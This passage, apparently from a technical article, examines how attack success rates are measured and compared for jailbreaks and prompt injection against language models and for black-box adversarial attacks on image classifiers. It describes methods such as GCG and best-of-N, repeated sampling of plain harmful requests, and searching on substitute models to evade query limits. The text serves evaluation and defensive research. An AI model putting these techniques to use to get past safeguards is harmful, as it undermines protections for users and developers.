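The model also assumes that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the next. Real attackers can learn from refusals, which would make later attempts more effective. A service can also suspend an account after several refused attempts, much as an image filter penalises flagged queries. The values of α and β are specific to one combination of attack, target model, judge and set of requests, so those fitted for one attack can't be reused for a better one. Feng and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,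 not the most expensive frontier models.

### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that the test measure those quantities accurately. Confidence intervals don't help if either condition fails, because they account only for chance variation.

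Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had 31%. But for each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and an automatic scorer chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG produced one reply. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate prompts from its 500 search steps.

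They then reran part of the experiment with 100 requests, sampling 49 replies to each request under each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. Greater randomness lowered the probability of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. As with Systems A and B, the average did not show this change in how risk was spread across requests.

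A new attack should be compared with repeating the plain request. In a study by Chu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 plain requests on a single try, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the model complied with 83%. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point difference may not be real.

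Two papers can use the same name for different quantities even when they allow the same number of attempts. "Top-1" sometimes means the share of requests on which at least one prompt template succeeds, and sometimes the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

The choice of test requests can make a measured attack success rate invalid. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which they classed as violations of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of the ten requests in this category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Counting answers to allowed requests as successful attacks makes a model look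 less safe than it is.

The judge is another source of error. Let *r* be the true success rate for single attempts, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = t\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The first system scores 46% if the judge has *t* = 76% and *f* = 16% on it, and the second scores 60% if the judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 30%. The judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

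Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one published test, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False positives inflate the measured attack success rate more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags a random 1% of its replies. Its measured ASR@1 is 1% and its ASR@100 is 63%, the same as for System A. If the judge's mistakes are concentrated on a few requests, the increase is smaller. A tester can check for false positives by having people read the replies that the judge counted as successes.

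### Finding a prompt and sampling replies

Two attacks with the same *N* may require very different amounts of work. AdversariaLLM's tools measure effort in queries (counted as passes through the model), elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. They also record the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies to it. Most of the effort in GCG goes into finding a prompt, while most of the effort in Best-of-N, an attack that makes many easily made variations, goes into sampling.

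Suppose a search-heavy attack uses 10,000 queries to find a prompt that then works half the time, so it needs two more queries on average. A sampling-heavy attack does no search but works only 1% of the time, so it needs 100 queries on average. For a single request, the search-heavy attack needs 10,002 queries, about 100 times as many. If the same prompt works for 1,000 different requests, the search-heavy attack needs only 12 queries per request, fewer than the sampling-heavy attack. A single total that combines search and sampling queries would not show that the comparison depends on the number of requests.

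An attacker may also search on a substitute model. The target then never receives those 10,000 queries, so a limit on how often users may query it won't stop the search.

As with image attacks, the code used to run an attack can affect the result. *AdversariaLLM* found that existing tools sometimes counted sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that no typed prompt could produce, much like the image attacks that sent pixel values outside the range of any image file. Fixing this and other token-handling errors raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights and requests. A tester using the old code would have overstated those models' safety.

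### Developers' figures

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts. Anthropic did this for prompt injection in the Claude Opus 5 system card, its July 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page.

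One test in the card uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. Based on these rounded figures, Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's with one attempt and ten times within 15. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, Sol's rate would have reached about 38% within 15 attempts, so its risk seems to be concentrated in some scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through public services that may include some, so the results aren't entirely comparable.

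For other tests, the card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken at least once. The table covers models that reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards. The last column gives the share of scenarios that would have been broken at least once if every scenario had been equally vulnerable.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Share if risk were equal |
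|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 68% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Opus 5, browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (58%) | over 99% |

The first two rows are a real example of the difference between Systems A and B. Almost the same share of attempts succeeded in both, but the coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes came from one. Because there were only 14 computer-use scenarios, a success in one more would raise the share of scenarios broken from 7% to 14%.

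The attacker broke 33% of the coding scenarios and 9% of the browser-use scenarios, but these figures aren't comparable because the attacker had 20 times as many attempts per scenario in coding. Coding looks much safer when measured by attempt, with 0.56% succeeding compared with 3.70% in browser use, but the attacks and scenarios differed, which limits what these figures can show.

A safeguard can also appear to help on one measure and hurt on the other. In the coding test, filters that look for injected instructions lowered the share of successful attempts against another model, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. These percentages correspond to about 36 and 33 successes out of 8,000 attempts, so chance could explain both changes.

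An earlier card shows an even larger change with the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Because the reported rates for this one model range from 0% to 78.6%, a success rate is hard to interpret without the task, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

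Reporting attack success by number of attempts isn't yet standard. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success changed with more attempts.

Many attempts don't guarantee a strong test. Anthropic describes its evaluations as deliberately permissive, since the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. But in the coding test, the attacker had practised against earlier models and then used what it had learned on the new ones. An attacker that practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might have broken more than 13 scenarios.

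Willison (2026) warned that the failure of 6,000 prompt-injection attempts in one case did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to better attacks.

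## What makes robustness figures comparable

As with success rates for language models, readers should check that two robustness figures for image classifiers concern the same kind of attacker before comparing them.

### Four questions about the attacker

Suya and colleagues classify attackers by four questions:

1. Can the attacker query the target before sending the final picture? Somebody who writes malware may have no way to try it on the victim's detector first.
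2. What does each reply contain: only a label, the scores of the top few labels, or every score?
3. How well does the attacker's own data match the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely?
4. Does the attacker have enough of that data to train a useful model?

An attacker who can't query gets no replies, so the first two questions have four possible combined answers. With three answers to the third and two to the fourth, there are 24 kinds of attacker. The 164 attacks in the survey cover only 12 of these kinds. None of the attacks assumes that the attacker has plenty of data but that it matches the target's training data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Anyone can download a large set of pictures, but few outsiders have a company's training data. Hard-label research is especially narrow, since 22 of the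 30 hard-label attacks in the survey's table assume the attacker has no data.

A downloaded model counts as data in this scheme because, if its training images resemble the target's, the attacker benefits from them without having them. Two papers can therefore both state that their attacks need no training data, even though one uses four ImageNet networks as substitute models and the other uses none.

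### Giving the older attack the same resources

ODS-RGF lost its advantage over the Square Attack when Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four substitute models. The Square Attack then succeeded on every picture, in an average of 117 queries, while ODS-RGF failed on 2.3%. That average suggests that about 95% of the adversarial pictures built on the substitutes fooled the target at the first query, if the others were as hard as usual for the Square Attack.

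*TransferBench* (Brau and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with attacks that build adversarial images on several substitute models and use the target's replies to improve them. In 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the replies brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims.

An attacker can always ignore information, which is how the hard-label attack SignFlip could beat an attack that used top-*k* scores. A new attack that uses both scores and substitute models should therefore beat a plain transfer attack, the best hard-label attack and the simple combination that Suya and colleagues tried. A robustness test overstates the model's safety if it leaves out any of these that would have done better than the attacks it includes.

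### Comparing attacks by running time

Papers on transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of steps on the substitute model, often ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that attackers want as many successes as possible in the time they have, regardless of the number of steps, and that one attack's steps can take twice as long as another's.

In one comparison, targeted attacks ran for 30 minutes on each batch of five pictures, all on the same machine. After 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM had a slightly lower success rate than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM is almost twice as fast, so it had a higher success rate when both ran for the same time. With a long enough run, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and this took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a slower attack.

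The ranking of two hard-label attacks, BayesOpt and RayS, also depended on whether they were compared by number of queries or by running time. BayesOpt builds a statistical model of the area around a picture and uses it to choose each query. With few queries, it succeeded on more pictures than RayS in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. However, its calculations become very slow as queries accumulate, and RayS had a much higher success rate for the same local running time.

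Running time depends on the hardware, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, so 30 minutes on one graphics card isn't equivalent to 30 minutes on another. Running time also matters less when the attack spends most of it waiting for a remote service to answer. For attacks that query the target, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting both local running time and the number of queries. Time may matter more than queries to an attacker who has the model in a secure enclave on their own hardware.

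The tester also needs a rule for when to stop. A transfer attack typically fools its own substitutes almost immediately, while its success rate on the target is still low. Stopping then makes the target look more robust than it is. But running the attack for longer can reduce its success on the target. Against one adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the substitutes kept rising. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of attacks that don't have the target's weights, found that attacks using momentum (a running sum of past gradients) also did best with ten steps and then got worse. Most other transfer attacks levelled off at about 50 steps.

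### Other choices that change the figure

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so they make a model look more robust. Suya and colleagues couldn't get BayesOpt to succeed in targeted attacks within its limit of 1,000 queries. In an untargeted test, the Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which adds only random noise. A high success rate in such an easy test is weak evidence that the attack searches well.

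A hard-label attack can also fail before its search begins, if it doesn't find a starting picture that the model mislabels. In one analysis, Zheng and colleagues recorded query counts only for pictures where this first stage succeeded. An average of those counts may leave out some of the hardest pictures.

The choice of test pictures can also affect attack success rates. Suya and colleagues used 100 ImageNet pictures that all six of their target models classified correctly. This avoids confusion over denominators, but such pictures are probably further from the decision boundary than average, which would lower the success rates. Zheng and colleagues found that some pictures resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries, and the ones they examined were far from the boundary.

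Robustness figures also depend on image size. When Zheng and colleagues ran L∞ attacks on ImageNet images of different sizes, the attacks succeeded less often on smaller ones. This may be partly because, at a fixed L∞ limit, the largest possible L2 change is proportional to the image's width, so shrinking an image from 224 × 224 to 64 × 64 pixels divides that change by 3.5. Preprocessing such as cropping can also raise the measured distance without making the system safer.

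Errors in the code can raise or lower the figure. Wu and colleagues cite published success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries and conclude that common mistakes had made attacks look more effective than they are against cloud services. Even when the code is correct, an attack may work better on some models than on others. Duwe notes in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) that some earlier hard-label attacks perform inconsistently across networks.

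Duwe used automated tools to choose the settings of a new attack. Such tuning can improve an attack, but the tester should tune on different pictures from those in the final test. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of an attack, each on its own 100 pictures, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. The best of the 20 will typically score about 59% by luck. The effect is smaller if all 20 versions use the same pictures, because their results tend to rise and fall together. A tester could instead run all 20 versions on every picture and count a success if any of them works. This is a valid way to find more adversarial examples, but an attacker would need 20 times as many queries to do the same.

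### Sampling error and paired tests

A test on a random sample of *n* pictures has a sampling error even if the attack is perfect. If the measured share is *p*, the usual 95% margin is:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error for a measured rate is largest when the rate is 50%, where it is about 9.8 percentage points for 100 pictures, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 5,000. Zheng and colleagues checked the effect of the sample by drawing five sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one picture per class. The results varied little between sets, and the attacks ranked in the same order.

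This margin covers only the choice of pictures. It doesn't include error from a weak search or variation from the attack's own random choices, which a tester can measure by repeating the attack.

The difference between two robustness figures has a larger margin of error than either figure alone, about 4.4 points if each figure comes from a separate set of 1,000 pictures. Suppose Model A classifies 520 pictures correctly under attack and Model B, tested on a separate set, classifies 490. Chance could easily explain Model A's three-point lead.

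With the same 1,000 pictures, a tester can compare the models picture by picture. Suppose both models survive the attack on 480 pictures and both fail on 470. These 950 pictures don't help to decide which model is better. Of the other 50, Model A alone survives on 40 and Model B alone on 10. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 42,000 tests. This comparison is called McNemar's test. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, 40 and 10, the margin for the difference is:

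$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The margin here is 1.4 points, so Model A's lead is 3.0 ± 1.4 points. This test is more precise because it removes the variation from pictures that are easy or hard for both models. It helps much less when the models often disagree. If their disagreements split 215 to 185, the lead would still be 3.0 points, but the margin would be 3.9.

### What BlackboxBench fixes and leaves open

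Shared test suites remove some of these differences by using the same code, images and models for every attack. *BlackboxBench* covers 29 query-based attacks (16 that use scores and 13 that use only labels) and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues report 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one model in one setting. The evaluations used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 images from ImageNet, and included targeted and untargeted attacks under L2 and L∞. Attacks of the same type also share most of their code, so they differ mainly in their core method.

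The suite does not specify what resources the attacker has. CISA, the best of its 13 hard-label attacks, uses a substitute model, while RayS, the best of those based on random search, does not. Ranking the two together repeats the problem in the original comparison of ODS-RGF and the Square Attack.

Evaluators must also choose an attack, and that choice can greatly change the result. On defended ImageNet models, Opt and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, while RayS and another attack succeeded on more than 70%. Someone who used only Sign-OPT could have reported one of these defences as perfectly robust.

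Zheng and colleagues compare the robustness of different networks by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. This can give very different models the same score. An average of 500 queries with a 50% success rate gives 1,000, and so does 1,000 queries with a 100% success rate, although the first model resists half of the attacks and the second resists none. Zheng and colleagues also don't show how the success rate of hard-label attacks changes with the perturbation limit, reasoning that these attacks start from an image the model already misclassifies. But a tester can compare the final distance with any limit.

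The public code may not match the paper. In November 2025, the *BlackboxBench* README listed only seven score-based and eight hard-label attacks, none published after 2020. CISA was missing, as was MCG, the best score-based attack in the paper. The README also described the analysis tools as still to come and named a different set of 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the one the paper used for query-based attacks. The list may be out of date. A month later, SCLBD, the Shenzhen laboratory that runs the project, named all 59 attacks on its *BlackboxBench* website and promised continuous updates. Anyone who cites a result from the suite should still state which version of the code and which pictures produced it.

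### Comparing 70% with 45%

*Back in Black* proposes that readers work out the threat model behind each success rate before comparing rates from different papers. Suppose Papers A and B test the same ImageNet network with the same weights and report robustness of 70% and 45%. In both papers, the attacker sees only the network's predicted label and succeeds if that label is wrong.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Can a reader convert it? |
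|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the figure | 100% minus ASR | robust accuracy | yes, using clean accuracy |
| Pictures | 1,000, all correct before the attack | 5,000, random | yes, using clean accuracy |
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 75% | no need |
| Queries per picture | 1,000 | 10,000 | yes, if Paper B gives results at 1,000 |
| Limit | L2, 3.0 | L∞, 4/255 | no |
| Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS | no |
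| Picture size | 256 × 256, then a crop to 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | only with the distance for each picture |

The two papers' figures first need the same denominator. Paper A's attack failed on 70% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, which were 75% of all pictures. Its robust accuracy over all pictures is therefore 0.70 × 75%, or 52.5%, which reduces the gap between the papers from 25 points to 7.5. The sampling margin for this difference is about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

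Suppose Paper B also plots its results against queries and shows 54% robust accuracy after 1,000. A reader can use this figure if RayS would have made the same queries with a budget of 1,000. The papers' figures are then 52.5% and 54%, and the remaining difference is within the margin.

This agreement could still be a coincidence, because the other differences may cancel out. No formula converts a success rate from one norm to another, but the limits can be compared in one direction. On these pictures, any change within an L∞ limit of 1.97/255 also has an L2 length of at most 3.0. Every picture on which Paper B's attack succeeded with such a small change therefore has an adversarial example within Paper A's limit. A picture on which the attack failed may still have one.

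The crop makes Paper A's test harder for the attacker. If HopSkipJump spreads its change evenly over the 256 × 256 picture, an L2 limit of 3.0 leaves a change of about 2.6 in the part the network receives. The effect on the success rate depends on how many pictures have distances near the limit, which Paper A doesn't report.

Four runs on the same 1,000 pictures, drawn from Paper B's random sample, would show where the remaining differences come from:

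1. HopSkipJump under L2, with the crop, as in Paper A.
2. HopSkipJump under L2, without the crop.
3. HopSkipJump under L∞, without the crop.
4. RayS under L∞, without the crop, as in Paper B.

Each run changes one part of the evaluation, and the tester can compare consecutive runs with a paired test. At 1,000 queries per picture, the four runs need 4 million queries, or about 11 hours at 100 queries a second. At 10,000 queries per picture, they would take four to five days. To estimate robustness under L∞, the tester should count a picture as broken if either of the last two runs breaks it, and report twice the query budget of a single run.

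### What to report

- The attacker's query access, the contents of each reply, and any data or pretrained models. Without these, readers may credit a better search for an advantage that came from extra resources.
- Clean accuracy and the denominator of every rate. These prevent readers from treating 100% minus ASR as robust accuracy.
- The goal, norm, perturbation limit, picture size and preprocessing. These prevent comparisons between tests that allow different changes.
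- Results at several query counts, with flagged queries counted separately. These stop a larger budget from looking like a better attack, and show the cost on services that penalise some queries.
- Local running time and hardware. These expose attacks that look good only because each query or step involves a lot of computation.
- The code version, starting procedure and stopping rule. These help readers to tell a robust model from a faulty or unfinished attack.
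- The pictures used for tuning, kept separate from the test set. This prevents lucky settings from inflating the success rate.
- The same attack's result on an undefended model. This prevents a weak attack from making a defence look strong.
- The identity of each test picture, its smallest successful distance and the query count at which the attack reached it. These allow paired tests, so that readers don't mistake chance for a real difference.
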